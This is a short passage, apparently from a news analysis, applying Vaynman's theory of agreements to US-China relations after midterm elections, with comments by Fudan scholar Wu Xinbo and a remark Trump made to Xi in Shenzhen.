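Under Vaynman's theory, American politics matters too. Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections in November, as Reagan's had in 1986. But Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan, told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. If Chinese leaders agree, the elections created little of the uncertainty that Vaynman thinks makes agreements possible. The next presidential election may create more. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge ..." but Trump leaves office in January 2029.
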